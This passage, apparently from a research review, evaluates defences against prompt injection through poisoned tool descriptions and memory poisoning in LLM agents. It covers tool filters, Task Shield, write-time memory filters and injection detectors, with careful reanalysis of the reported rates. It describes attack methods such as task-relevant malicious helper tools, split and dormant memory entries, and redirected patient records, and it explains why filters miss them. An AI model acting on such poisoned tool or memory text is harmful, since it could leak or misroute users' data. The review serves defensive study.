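The undefended rates differ partly because the team adapted the poison for DRIFT and Progent to mislead the part of each system that writes the rules, and partly because results vary from run to run. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 18 of 20 travel tasks in the run paired with the system prompt warning, but on only 12 in the run paired with the repeated request. The apparent increases under the repeated request and DRIFT are each four tasks out of 97. They suggest that neither defence helped much, but are too small to show that either made the agent less safe.

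The tool filter reduced successful attacks from 41 to 10. Shi, Wang and colleagues conclude that existing defences transfer poorly to poisoned descriptions, which seems too harsh on this filter. The agent completed nine fewer clean tasks with the filter, eight of them in the workspace suite, where only two of 40 attacks had succeeded without it. The filter also saves money because the agent reads fewer descriptions. On GPT-4o-mini, the clean tasks took 0.49 million tokens with the filter and 0.84 million without any defence.

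However, the test favoured the filter because tasks seldom needed the poisoned tools, so dropping irrelevant tools would also remove most of the poisoned ones. In a separate test on GPT-4o-mini, the team poisoned four critical, frequently used tools and added a poisoned imitation of a legitimate one. Without a defence, the attack success rate rose from 10.31% to 19.59%, but the team tested only Tool-Guard against this version.

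In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including newer ones, on AgentDojo, placing the same injected text in either a tool's output or its description. On Gemini 3 Flash, attack success averaged 8.8% through outputs and 74.6% through descriptions. GPT-4.1 showed the reverse, with 54.9% through outputs and 6.8% through descriptions. On GPT-5.4, attack success was 29.4 percentage points higher through descriptions. A developer who tested only poisoned outputs could therefore badly misjudge how safe a model is.

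How well the defences worked also depended on where the attack text was. Spotlighting and repeating the request substantially reduced the success of attacks through tool outputs, but attacks through tool descriptions still succeeded much more often. A tool filter that took the descriptions into account suppressed both. Filtering also worked well in the Tool-Guard paper, and this result suggests that its success there wasn't specific to GPT-4o.

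In both studies, the filter could prevent irrelevant descriptions from influencing the plan because it removed them before the agent began planning. A relevance check on the tool the agent is about to call would come too late, because that tool may be legitimate and suit the request, as in *MCPTox*.

### When the poisoned tool is one the task needs

In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested AgentDojo's tool filter on malicious tools designed to suit the task. Each posed as a helper for a legitimate tool, for example by offering to prepare its input or process its results. It provided that service but could also collect or alter the user's data.

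The team chose ten legitimate tools that agents had already used with such helpers. The filter lowered the rate at which agents used the helper from 77.78% to 67.44% when it was meant to run before the legitimate tool, and from 73.33% to 56.52% when it was meant to run afterwards. The filtered rates are 87% and 77% of the unfiltered ones, compared with 24% in the Tool-Guard paper. The two studies differ in other ways too, but a relevance filter should be expected to do worse against tools that look relevant.

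Li and colleagues nevertheless found the filter more effective than the three other defences they tried, but it sometimes removed useful tools. When a user asked about stock prices, it dropped both the malicious tool and the web search tool, probably because the model classed a search engine as unnecessary. A malicious tool could also get past the filter if its description claimed the tool was important, which brought attack success back to roughly the undefended level.

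An attacker can also poison the description of an established tool that the task needs. *When the Manual Lies* compared this with adding a new malicious tool, using eight models from 2024 and 2025. Attacks through established tools succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 82.8% for attacks through new tools. The description presented the harmful step as necessary for the tool to work. If the user's task is to read a file, a relevance filter has to keep the file reader, along with its poisoned description.

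### Checking the agent's actions

Some defences check what the agent is about to do, because a relevant tool can be malicious and a legitimate tool can do harm. *MCPTox* recommends comparing each tool call with the user's original intent before the software runs it. Task Shield, a defence presented at the ACL 2025 conference on language processing, works on this principle. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Task Shield* that a defence should check whether a step serves the user's goals, since an unwanted instruction may look harmless in itself.

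Task Shield first uses a language model to list the user's goals. It then extracts the instructions from each later message, including the agent's proposed tool calls and any instructions in tool outputs. The model gives each instruction $e$ a score $c(e, t)$ between 0 and 1 for how much it contributes to each user goal $t$. With $T_u$ as the set of user goals, the total is

$$C(e) = \sum_{t \in T_u} c(e, t).$$

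Task Shield scores how much an instruction contributes to each of the user's goals, and treats it as misaligned if the scores total zero. Suppose a user wants to book a meeting room and tell the team about it. Looking up free rooms might score 0.8 for the booking and 0.1 for the message, a total of 0.9, so the call goes ahead. Deleting a file would score zero for both, so Task Shield would block the call, remind the agent of the user's goals and let it try again. The rule is lenient because an instruction passes if it contributes even slightly to one goal.

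On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield lowered attack success from 47.69% to 2.07%, compared with 6.84% for the tool filter in the same study. The agent completed 73.20% of clean tasks, up from 69.07% without a defence. On GPT-4o-mini, attack success fell from 27.19% to 2.23%. On both models, attacks succeeded most often in the banking suite (6.25%), perhaps because many of the users' own tasks there involve payments. Jia and colleagues ran each task once, on one benchmark and one family of models. They warn that weaker models may judge alignment poorly and that attackers could adapt to the defence.

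The Task Shield tests used only attacks that came through tool outputs, so they don't show how well it handles poisoned descriptions. Task Shield examines messages from the user, the agent and the tools, but not the descriptions themselves. It would still check any tool call that a poisoned description led to, and a call can fail that check because of its inputs, for example if an email meant for Alice is addressed to Bob. In principle, Task Shield could therefore catch the largest group of attacks in *MCPTox*, where the poison changes the inputs of a call that the user wanted.

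The closest evidence comes from a reduced version of Tool-Guard, in which Shi, Wang and colleagues kept only the check on proposed tool calls. A language model judged whether the tool suited the request and whether its inputs came from either the request or earlier results. Attacks succeeded 2.06% of the time, the same as with the full system. But the agent completed 55.67% of clean tasks, compared with 76.29% without any defence, and 26.80% of tasks under attack, compared with 54.64%. Rejecting a call doesn't remove the poisoned description from the agent's input, so the agent probably kept proposing the attacker's step instead of continuing with the task.

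Checks on actions also have trouble when the attacker's goal resembles the user's. A call to a malicious tool that suits the request serves the user's goal, so the check will probably allow it. Even the full version of Tool-Guard failed on a few tasks where the goals were similar. In one, the user wanted the agent to summarise an article and send it to a colleague, while the attacker wanted messages posted to another channel. Shi, Wang and colleagues believe the checking model couldn't reliably distinguish the two goals.

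## Filters that check a memory before it is stored

Checking an agent's actions against the user's request becomes harder once the agent's memory has been poisoned. If an attacker plants a note that the user wants every invoice copied to an outside address, sending the copy appears to follow the user's wishes. Write-time filters try to prevent this by examining each candidate memory before the agent's software saves it.

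The best filters so far work fairly well. In the most detailed test, an LLM judge cut the share of corrupted answers from 62.55% to 17.84%, and a combination of simpler checks cut it to 10.70%. Most of the attacks that still worked used entries that become harmful only alongside other entries or in a particular later situation. Other tests found much weaker filters, including one that rejected every entry and one that let the agent's memory fill up with poisoned entries.

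### What the filter can and can't see

*The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts write-time defences into content scans, source tags and anomaly scores. A content scan looks for signs of an attack in the text. A tagging system records where each entry came from and admits only verified ones. An anomaly score measures how much an entry differs from what the filter expects. In each case the software makes a decision about one entry at a time. If $x$ is the candidate entry, $c$ is the channel it came through and $M_{t-1}$ is the memory so far, the software stores the entry only if

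$$r(x, c, M_{t-1}) \le \theta,$$

where $r$ is the filter's risk score and $\theta$ is a threshold. Some filters ignore the channel or the existing memory and score the text alone.

The harm an entry does also depends on the user's later requests and on the other entries the agent retrieves with it, and the filter has access to neither. For example, a note that the finance team has a second mailbox is harmless by itself, but it becomes dangerous if a later note gives an outsider's address for that mailbox and a user then asks the agent to send the team a report. The filter also usually can't determine whether an entry is true.

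Filtering a memory before it is stored has practical advantages. The filter runs once per entry instead of once per request, and it checks the wording that will be stored, after the agent has summarised or rephrased its source. But the rephrasing can remove the command that a detector would have looked for.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a filter built from two LLM judges. The first judge scores the candidate entry from 0 to 1 on each of seven checklist items. Ordinary code then rejects the entry if its vulnerability score is below 0.6 or its overall score is below 0.4. If the entry passes, the second judge reads its scores and looks for signs that the entry hijacked the first judge.

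The checklist also shows how hard the judge's question is. An entry gets the lowest vulnerability score if it could change the agent's behaviour, but many useful memories are meant to do that, such as a user's instruction to pay suppliers by bank transfer from now on.

### Early detectors on stored plans

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested two detectors on agents that save a plan after each task and look up similar plans when a new task arrives. The attacker uses a prompt injection during one task so that the saved plan includes a call to the attacker's tool. An agent that later copies the plan may make the same call. The detectors checked plans after the agent retrieved them rather than before it stored them, but a filter at either stage has to judge the text by its content.

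The LLM judge missed 66.0% of the poisoned plans and flagged 20.0% of the clean ones, so it was only 1.7 times as likely to flag a poisoned plan as a clean one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judging model may not understand the agent's reasoning well enough to notice a small malicious change in a multi-step plan.

Across the 13 models in the study, miss rates ranged only from 65.4% to 67.1%, and false-alarm rates from 19.3% to 20.4%. This is strange, because the models differed widely in their ability as agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed all the clean tasks and Mixtral-8x7B completed none, yet their miss rates were 66.3% and 66.5%.

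The paper doesn't explain the narrow spread. It also describes the judge as the agent's own model in one passage but refers to external models in another. If a single outside model judged the plans for all 13 agents, similar results would be unsurprising, and the 13 rows would be closer to one test repeated 13 times than to evidence that all models are equally poor judges.

The other detector was a perplexity threshold. Zhang and colleagues tried values between 2.4 and 4.8 and found none that worked well. Low thresholds flagged too many clean plans, and high ones missed too many poisoned plans. They point out that an attacker's step, such as a single tool call, can be simpler than a normal one, so it need not have higher perplexity.

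These figures are a poor guide to how much harm the detectors would have prevented. Without any defence, the memory attack succeeded only 7.92% of the time on average, so most of the poisoned plans that the judge missed would probably have had no effect.

### Injection detectors on incoming text

In June 2026, Dash and colleagues tested whether existing prompt injection detectors also protect an agent's memory. They used MPBench, which contains 3,240 attacks in six classes and 2,997 harmless cases. Both of their agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, ran on GPT-OSS-120B.

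Without a defence, the agents stored the poison in 50.46% of cases on average, and a stored entry influenced a later session 41.05% of the time. The agents differed widely. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the results shows that the poison was both stored and followed in about 43% of cases on Hermes and 5% on OpenClaw.

Part of this difference comes from the agents' rules about what to save. When the attacker presented a false fact as ordinary policy, with no command to remember it, Hermes stored it 64.50% of the time and OpenClaw only 8.33%, although they used the same model. A narrow rule about what to save acts as a write-time filter that adds little overhead. It probably also makes the agent remember fewer useful things, but Dash and colleagues didn't measure this.

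They then tested four prompt injection detectors. For three of them, they also tested a version they had retrained or adapted for memory poisoning, and the table gives the original version's figures first. Strong-signal attacks contain a detectable pattern, such as a command, and weak-signal attacks don't.

| Detector | Clean texts flagged | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught |
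|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.33% → 5.33% | 51.67% → 48.33% | 18.34% → 46.66% |
| CommandSans | 45.00% → 8.67% | 68.33% → 72.78% | 28.34% → 43.33% |
| PromptArmor | 1.00% → 2.67% | 84.44% → 74.45% | 42.50% → 42.34% |
| DataFilter | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |

PromptArmor, which ran on a 70-billion-parameter model, did best. It caught most strong-signal attacks with very few false alarms but missed more than half of the weak-signal ones. DataFilter flagged clean texts more often than poisoned ones.

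Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining brought no meaningful improvement. That seems too negative about PIGuard, a small classifier whose detection of weak-signal attacks rose by 28 percentage points while its false alarms rose by five. But all three retrained detectors caught between 42% and 47% of weak-signal attacks, despite their different designs and sizes. This fits the researchers' view that the text often doesn't contain enough information to identify the attack. The sample was probably small. Nearly all the overall percentages are multiples of a third of a point, which suggests about 300 attacks and 300 clean texts rather than the full benchmark.

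The detectors scanned the text entering the agent, not the entries it proposed to save. Dash and colleagues argue that each entry should be checked when the agent tries to save it, because software can then compare the entry with what the agent may store and which addresses it may contact. They didn't build such a check.

### MemPoison and its three kinds of attack

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, July 2026) contains the most detailed test of write-time filters. Its benchmark has 1,227 hand-checked cases. In each case, the agent starts with honest background memories, and the attacker then adds one or more entries. Later the agent receives an ordinary request that has a clean answer and a poisoned answer. The corruption rate is the share of the agent's answers that match the poisoned one.

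The cases fall into three levels:

- **Direct attacks** (353 cases) use a single harmful entry, such as a false claim that a company's service has moved to a new address.
- **Split attacks** (253 cases) spread the claim over several entries that look harmless separately. One might mention a second server, another might praise its speed and a third might give its address.
- **Dormant attacks** (621 cases) use an entry that matters only in a particular later context, such as a rule about who should receive the month-end report.

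The poison arrives in a user's message, a tool's output or a note from another agent. For each request, the agent retrieves the three entries that share the most words with it. The team tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 and ran each test five times. Without a defence, corruption ranged from 54.67% on GPT-4o to 66.87% on the newer GPT-5.

The table gives averages over the ten models. Clean accuracy is the share of requests the agent answers correctly when the attacker has added nothing.

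| Defence | Clean accuracy | All attacks | Direct | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.40% | 62.55% | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Standard perplexity | 61.28% | 58.64% | 50.49% | 45.18% | 68.75% |
| Adapted perplexity | 93.15% | 30.47% | 20.72% | 28.12% | 36.97% |
| PromptGuard | 93.27% | 27.65% | 12.57% | 30.38% | 35.11% |
| Consistency check | 93.71% | 20.09% | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
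| LLM judge | 93.81% | 17.84% | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
| Combination | 93.77% | 10.70% | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

Many of the cases are rewordings of one another and belong to 373 families. When Gao and colleagues weighted each family equally, corruption was 65.34% without a defence, 14.48% with the LLM judge and 9.08% with the combination, so repeated wording doesn't account for the result.

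### How the filters reached these figures

The standard perplexity filter harmed the agent more than it hindered the attacker. Clean memories are full of web addresses, server names and settings, which tend to have higher perplexity than fluent poisoned text. Gao and colleagues set their thresholds to keep about 85% of a separate sample of clean memories, but clean accuracy still fell by a third, which suggests that the filter removed far more than 15% of the memories the tasks needed. The filter also raised corruption from direct attacks by five percentage points, probably because it deleted clean entries that would have competed with the poisoned ones.

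The adapted version mixes perplexity with two comparisons between the entry and the existing memory:

$$r(x) = 0.58\,p + 0.26\,d + 0.16\,n.$$

Here $p$ is the perplexity score, $d$ measures how far the entry's meaning drifts from a summary of the memory, and $n$ measures how much of the entry is new. The filter rejects entries that score above 0.72. If each part runs from 0 to 1, perplexity contributes at most 0.58, which is not enough to reject an entry on its own. So much of the improvement probably came from comparing entries with the memory.

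Meta's PromptGuard classifier did slightly better than adapted perplexity. The LLM judge did better still, although it used a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B. The judge received the candidate entry, a label for its source and a shortened summary of the existing memory. The same model flagged most clean tool descriptions in Song and colleagues' test, but here the agent kept nearly all of its clean accuracy. The two tests used different questions and thresholds, and memories probably contain fewer instructions than tool descriptions.

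The consistency check uses no language model. It compares the candidate with each trusted entry already in memory and computes

$$r = 0.45\,a + 0.35\,b + 0.20\,u.$$

Here $a$ is the overlap in wording, $b$ indicates whether the two entries conflict on details such as addresses, and $u$ indicates whether the candidate contains words such as "replace" or "switch". The filter rejects the candidate if its highest score exceeds 0.58. Suppose memory contains the address of a service, and a new entry that shares half its wording with the stored one contains the claim that the service has moved. The filter rejects the new entry because its score is 0.225 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.775.

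If the candidate shares no wording with anything in memory, $a$ is zero and the score can't exceed 0.55, so a false claim about a subject the memory doesn't yet cover always passes. This helps explain why the check nearly eliminated direct attacks, which often contradict something already in memory, but left 27.80% corruption from dormant attacks, which can introduce a new rule.

The combination adds a novelty filter, which rejects entries with too many unfamiliar words and addresses. It also ranks entries from less trusted sources lower when the agent searches its memory, so the 10.70% doesn't come from write-time filtering alone. On its own, the ranking change lowered corruption only to 52.42%, but it cut split attacks from 51.73% to 17.04%, presumably by pushing at least one of the necessary fragments out of the top three.

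### Which attacks remained

A good write-time filter stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The LLM judge lowered corruption by 71%, the consistency check by 68% and the two together by 83%. Dormant attacks caused about two thirds of the corruption that remained with both filters in place, but they made up half of the benchmark and were the most successful kind without a defence.

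Gao and colleagues' conclusion that write-time filters handle direct attacks but fail much more often on dormant and split attacks fits the consistency check well, but not the LLM judge. The judge was less effective only against split attacks. Compared with no defence, it lowered corruption by 73% for direct attacks, 75% for dormant attacks and 57% for split attacks.

The benchmark may also make direct attacks look harder to stop than they usually are, because human reviewers threw out many in which the poison was too explicit, too easy to detect or not realistic enough. The remaining attacks are more subtle than a random sample would be.

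### What happened when the researchers removed the poison

To find out how the surviving poison worked, Gao and colleagues took cases in which the poison had got into memory and the agent had retrieved it. They removed the poisoned entries from the retrieved text, ran the same request again and compared the answers. If $s_p(y)$ measures how closely an answer $y$ matches the poisoned one, the effect of removing a set of entries $z$ is

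$$\Delta(z) = s_p(y) - s_p(y_{-z}),$$

where $y_{-z}$ is the answer without those entries. The table uses the simpler measure of how many answers were corrupted.

| Attack | Corrupted with poison | Corrupted after removal | Corrupted answers that became clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 37.39% | 1.06% | 95.7% |
| Split | 86.22% | 1.82% | 88.9% |
| Dormant | 53.92% | 2.99% | 92.2% |

The poison clearly caused the corrupted answers. Deleting it from the memory store and repeating the search gave similar results, so an operator who finds all the poisoned entries can usually repair the agent's behaviour by deleting them.

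Split attacks were the most powerful once the agent had retrieved all the fragments. Their overall rate was lower because the agent retrieved only three entries and missed a fragment in 38.59% of split cases, averaged over the write-time filters. The retrieval limit therefore provided some of the protection that the filters didn't. A developer who raises the limit loses this protection, and in tests without a defence, corruption from split attacks rose sharply when the agent retrieved more entries.

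The same analysis suggests that a filter doesn't need to catch every fragment. Removing two fragments together lowered the match with the poisoned answer by 0.478 on average. Removing one lowered it by about 0.327, roughly two thirds as much, judging by the paper's other figures.

For dormant attacks, removing the entry lowered the match by 0.414 when the later request met the attacker's condition. The drop was reported to be 0.242 smaller for an ordinary request, which implies a drop of only 0.172. Such an entry may appear harmless in everyday use for a long time.

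Gao and colleagues call these cases a structural blind spot because the harm arises after the filter has made its decision, but evidence of it may appear before then. When the last fragment of a split attack reaches the filter, the earlier fragments are already in memory, so a filter that compared the new fragment with them could detect the whole claim. A dormant entry often includes the condition that triggers it, so a judge can consider what would happen if that condition were met. This may be why the LLM judge performed well on dormant attacks. A believable false fact that contradicts nothing in memory is harder to catch.

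### What clean accuracy leaves out

The filters may do more harm than the clean accuracy figures suggest. In the clean runs, the agent had only its background memories, which the consistency check and the novelty filter let in without examining. The two filters therefore never judged an honest entry, so the combination's 93.77% is almost no evidence of how often it raises false alarms. If a service really had moved, the consistency check could give an honest notice of the move the same score as the attacker's version.

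A separate control experiment shows how much a filter could reduce correct answers by rejecting legitimate updates. Gao and colleagues removed a fact that the task needed from the background and supplied it later as a legitimate update, then used a filter that rejected every update. Only 3.70% of answers were corrupted, but only 2.20% of requests got a correct answer. The paper doesn't report this experiment for any other filter, so it isn't clear how many legitimate updates the combination would reject.

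The LLM judge's clean accuracy is more informative, because background memories were exempt only from the consistency and novelty checks. The source labels may still have helped the judge, since no poisoned memory was labelled as background.

The undefended corruption rates probably also overstate the danger to an agent with a large memory. When the team added 500 unrelated records to two existing memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, corruption was between 38.61% and 44.42%. Searching by meaning alone lowered it to about 21% on Mem0. The team didn't test any filters in this setting.

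### Trust scores that were too strict or too lax

A filter can also fail because its score measures the wrong thing. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues tested trust scores on an agent that answers questions about patients' health records. Hospital staff share the agent's memory, and the attacker is an ordinary user who claims that one patient's data has moved to another patient's number. If the agent stores this claim, it may later give a doctor the wrong patient's records.

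Each candidate memory receives a trust score between 0 and 1. A guard model first assesses whether the agent's code is safe and relevant to the question, and whether the answer is correct. Further checks, including a search for phrases that redirect one patient number to another, adjust the score. The software stores only entries with high scores. The team sent the agent 101 attack queries in each of two runs, using the same model as agent and guard within each run.

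With GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, the filter rejected all 23 candidate memories, including harmless ones, and scored none above 0.4. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with the maximum score of 1.0. About two thirds of the memories the agent stored (54) were poisoned, and the other 28 were harmless.

Careful calibration of the threshold, which the paper's abstract recommends, wouldn't have helped in the Gemini run. All the rejected entries scored 0.40 or less and all the accepted ones scored 1.0, so any threshold between those values would have let in the same 54 poisoned entries. The paper's conclusion gives a better explanation, which is that the filter measured the model's confidence instead of the entry's safety. An attacker can raise that confidence by giving a plausible reason for the change.

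Rejecting every memory isn't a safe fallback, because it leaves the agent without legitimate entries to counter a poisoned one that gets through. In an earlier experiment in the same study, the attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty, but only 6.67% of the time when it already held six legitimate entries. The experiment covered only one pair of patients, but the effect is large.

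Gao and colleagues adapted two defences from this study for their own benchmark and set new thresholds using clean examples. The defence that screens incoming text reduced corruption from 62.55% to 30.82%, and the one that cleans and scores candidate memories reduced it to 27.27%. The approach can therefore be moderately useful, though both defences did worse than the LLM judge.

Sunil and colleagues suggest checking claims against a trusted source outside the conversation. If an entry says a patient's data has moved to a new number, the software could look up both numbers in the hospital's database before storing the entry. The result wouldn't depend on how convincing the entry sounded, but the method works only for claims that some trusted record can confirm.

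## What the reported detection rates mean

A filter's miss rate doesn't measure how many otherwise successful attacks it stops. A filter that misses two thirds of poisoned texts might stop every attack that would have worked, or none of them.

Suppose that a share $s$ of malicious texts would succeed without a defence, and that a filter misses a share $m$ of all malicious texts. Let $a$ be the share that would succeed and also gets past the filter. If the filter does nothing except remove what it flags, attack success falls from $s$ to $a$, so the residual share, $a/s$, is also the share of would-be successful attacks that the filter misses. Papers that measure $s$ and $m$ in separate experiments leave $a$ unknown, but it has to lie within these limits:

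$$\max(0,\ s+m-1) \;\le\; a \;\le\; \min(s,\ m).$$

### Missed texts and missed successes

In the memory test in *Agent Security Bench*, the LLM judge missed 66.0% of the poisoned plans, but the attack succeeded only 7.92% of the time without any defence. If each attacked task had one poisoned plan, only about eight of every 100 poisoned plans would have worked, so at least 58 of the 66 that the judge missed (88%) would have been harmless.

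The judge might have caught all eight dangerous plans or none of them, so its residual share could be anything from 0% to 100%. If it was equally likely to miss plans that worked and plans that didn't, it would have lowered attack success from 7.92% to about 5.2%. Zhang and colleagues call the judge largely ineffective, which is fair for detection, but their figures don't show how many successful attacks it would have stopped. Even on Llama 3.1 8B, the model most vulnerable to this attack, success was only 25.65%, so at least 61% of the missed plans were harmless.

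ToolHijacker's malicious tools are the opposite case, because nearly all of them work. The descriptions written by a language model succeeded 96.43% of the time against GPT-4o on the MetaTool library, and windowed perplexity caught one of the seven tools. Removing that tool would leave 85% to 89% of the successful attacks, depending on how often it had succeeded. For the descriptions adjusted by an algorithm, windowed perplexity caught three of seven, which would leave 53% to 62%. These ranges are close to the miss rates of 86% and 57%, so here the miss rate is a good guide to the share of successful attacks that would remain.

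### What the memory filters left behind

*MemPoison* ran its agents with each filter in place, so its results give the residual share directly. With standard perplexity, for example, corruption was 58.64%, compared with 62.55% without a defence, so the residual share was 94%. The table gives the residual share for each defence and kind of attack.

| Defence | All attacks | Direct | Split | Dormant |
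|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard perplexity | 94% | 111% | 87% | 90% |
| Ranking by source | 84% | 96% | 33% | 94% |
| Novelty filter | 69% | 91% | 39% | 70% |
| Adapted perplexity | 49% | 46% | 54% | 48% |
| PromptGuard | 44% | 28% | 59% | 46% |
| Consistency check | 32% | 11% | 44% | 36% |
| LLM judge | 29% | 27% | 43% | 25% |
| Combination | 17% | 9% | 23% | 18% |

A residual share above 100% means attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it, so the share does not measure how many successful attacks the filter missed.

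Even the 94% figure makes standard perplexity look better than it is. Gao and colleagues also counted unclear answers, which matched neither the clean answer nor the poisoned one. Under attack, these rose from 4.64% without the filter to 9.12% with it, slightly more than the drop in corrupted answers. After subtracting the corrupted, mixed and unclear answers, about 27.7% of answers were clean without a defence, about 26.6% with standard perplexity and about 71% with the LLM judge.

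Standard perplexity detection therefore misses most successful attacks, both in these memories and in ToolHijacker's fluent tool descriptions. Known-answer detection caught none of ToolHijacker's tools. Structured prompts did just as badly against commands in tool responses. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the residual share was 89% with delimiters, 94% with a reminder and 100% with the sandwich defence.

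The claim that these defences miss most attacks is wrong for the LLM judge, the consistency check on memories, the combination of memory defences, and the tool filter in the Tool-Guard paper. With that filter, 24% of the attacks through poisoned descriptions that had succeeded without it still did. PromptGuard stopped just over half of the otherwise successful attacks on memory but missed most of the split ones. Adapted perplexity came too close to half to show whether the claim holds. For PromptArmor and DataSentinel on explicit tool poison, the published miss rates of 61% to 75% are shares of texts rather than of successful attacks, so they don't settle the question.

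### What a false-alarm rate costs

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections when malicious texts are rare. Shi and colleagues' ToolBench test had 9,650 benign tools and seven malicious ones. Plain perplexity flagged 0.85% of the benign tools, or about 82, and caught at most one malicious tool. Windowed perplexity flagged 2.99% of the benign tools, or about 289, and caught at most two malicious ones.

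At best, about one alarm in 83 was real for plain perplexity and one in 146 for the windowed version. At five minutes per alarm, someone would spend nearly seven hours finding one malicious tool with the plain version, or about 24 hours finding two with the windowed version. They would also have to recognise a malicious description written to look honest.

Even a detector that caught all seven malicious tools would raise mostly false alarms if it still flagged 0.85% of the honest ones. Only 8% of its 89 alarms would be real. For half of its alarms to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07%.

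Test sets can hide this problem because they often contain a far higher share of malicious texts than a real library does. Three quarters of the descriptions in Song and colleagues' test were poisoned. PromptArmor flagged 148 poisoned descriptions and two clean ones, so 99% of its alarms were correct. At the same rates on the ToolBench library, it would flag about three of the seven malicious tools and about 150 clean ones, so only 2% of its alarms would be correct.

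The same false-alarm rate can be acceptable when there are fewer items to scan. Someone who installs 20 harmless tools and scans them with a detector that has a 0.85% false-alarm rate has about a 16% chance of getting any false alarms. An agent that scans every tool output and memory would get them regularly.

The rates also depend on the texts in the test. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that LLM Guard, an established safeguard tool, was competitive on a standard injection benchmark but did much worse on less familiar text and on cases where harmless and malicious text looked alike. A developer who needs very few false alarms should therefore measure both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate on their own tools and memories.

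### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% only if their errors are independent, meaning that an attack that gets past the first filter is no more likely than any other to get past the second. On ToolBench, plain perplexity, windowed perplexity and known-answer detection each missed all seven descriptions written by a language model, so running all three would still have caught none of them.

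Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two filters that check the same text. If their miss rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share that both miss is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. When $\rho$ is zero, only the product remains. With two miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the filters together miss 5.5%, more than five times the 1% that multiplication predicts. The second filter is still useful, since it stops nearly half of what the first one misses, but it does much less than its own miss rate suggests.

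*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) is the closest test on agents of whether different checks miss the same actions. It used 560 actions that a check should block before an agent carries them out. Two LLM judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, they would both have missed 1.1% of the actions, but they both missed 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% on its own. Combined with one of the judges, it missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

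This suggests pairing an LLM judge with a different kind of check instead of a second judge, because using judges from different companies brought little extra independence. But the benefit also depends on how much the other check catches. On a separate set of actions, many involving cloud services, the rules missed 52.9%, so they could stop only about half of what a judge let through. Yang also does not claim that the rules and the judges are independent, because the sample was too small to rule out a modest correlation.

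A better score for one filter doesn't necessarily improve a combination of filters. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. Scores also depend on what counts as a catch. One judge often referred actions to a human, and its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counted as a catch and 9.8% if it didn't. The lower figure is only meaningful if somebody reviews the referrals.

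*MemPoison*'s combination can be checked in a similar way, because Gao and colleagues also tested its three parts separately. Multiplying the residual shares of the consistency check, the novelty filter and the ranking by source gives 19%, close to the 17% they measured. But this agreement hides a large difference for split attacks, where multiplication predicts 6% and the measured figure was 23%. Each part can stop a split attack by keeping one fragment away from the agent, and the same attacks may be easy for all three to disrupt. (The parts may also have had different settings in the combination.)

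False alarms add up as well. If any filter can reject a text, two filters that each flag 1% of clean texts will together flag up to 2%. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven jailbreak defences on an older model. It refused 83% of harmless requests, although the defences' separate results suggested it would refuse 60%. Some of the defences alter the text before the next one processes it, so results from separate tests may no longer apply.

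### Combinations tested on an agent

*Defense Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 defences on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in 52 ordered combinations of up to four. The attacks arrived in tool outputs, so the results are only indirect evidence about poisoned tool descriptions. Each row in the table comes from 40 clean runs and 240 attacked ones.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean tasks completed |
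|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 80.0% |
| PromptArmor | 9.2% | 72.5% |
| CommandSans | 8.8% | 72.5% |
| PromptArmor and CommandSans | 9.6% | 70.0% |
| Delimiters | 11.2% | 92.5% |
| Tool filter | 4.2% | 52.5% |
| Delimiters and tool filter | 0.4% | 77.5% |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, Task Shield and CommandSans | 0.0% | 5.0% |

PromptArmor and CommandSans both clean tool outputs by removing suspicious text. If each had reduced attack success by the same proportion in combination as it did alone, about 6% of attacks would have succeeded with both, but 9.6% did. That is only one or two more runs than with either alone, so adding the second cleaner probably did no harm, but it didn't visibly help.

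In this study, one attack succeeded in 240 runs when the agent used both the tool filter and delimiters around tool outputs. That is fewer than multiplying the two defences' separate attack success rates would predict. The agent also used 40% fewer tokens than it did without a defence.

That pair is unusually good, though. On average, pairs that combined a text defence with a limit or check on tools allowed 1.7% of attacks, compared with 7.1% for pairs of text defences. But they allowed only half a percentage point fewer attacks than their stronger member alone, so most of the protection came from one defence. Agents using these pairs also completed 16 percentage points fewer clean tasks than agents using only the member that did better on clean tasks. Tests with fixed attacks can also overstate how well a defence works. When attacks were tailored to three of the combinations, their success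 rate rose from at most 0.4% to between 8% and 11%.

### A broken agent can look secure

The combination of four defences stopped every fixed attack, but the agent completed only two of 40 clean tasks. In the attacked runs, it never sent a message, changed a file or took any other action with outside effects, although many of the users' own tasks required such actions.

The study's undefended Llama 3.1 8B, which failed at tool calls even without an attacker, also scored 0% and 5%. Judged by attack success alone, it would look safer than Gemini with delimiters and the tool filter.

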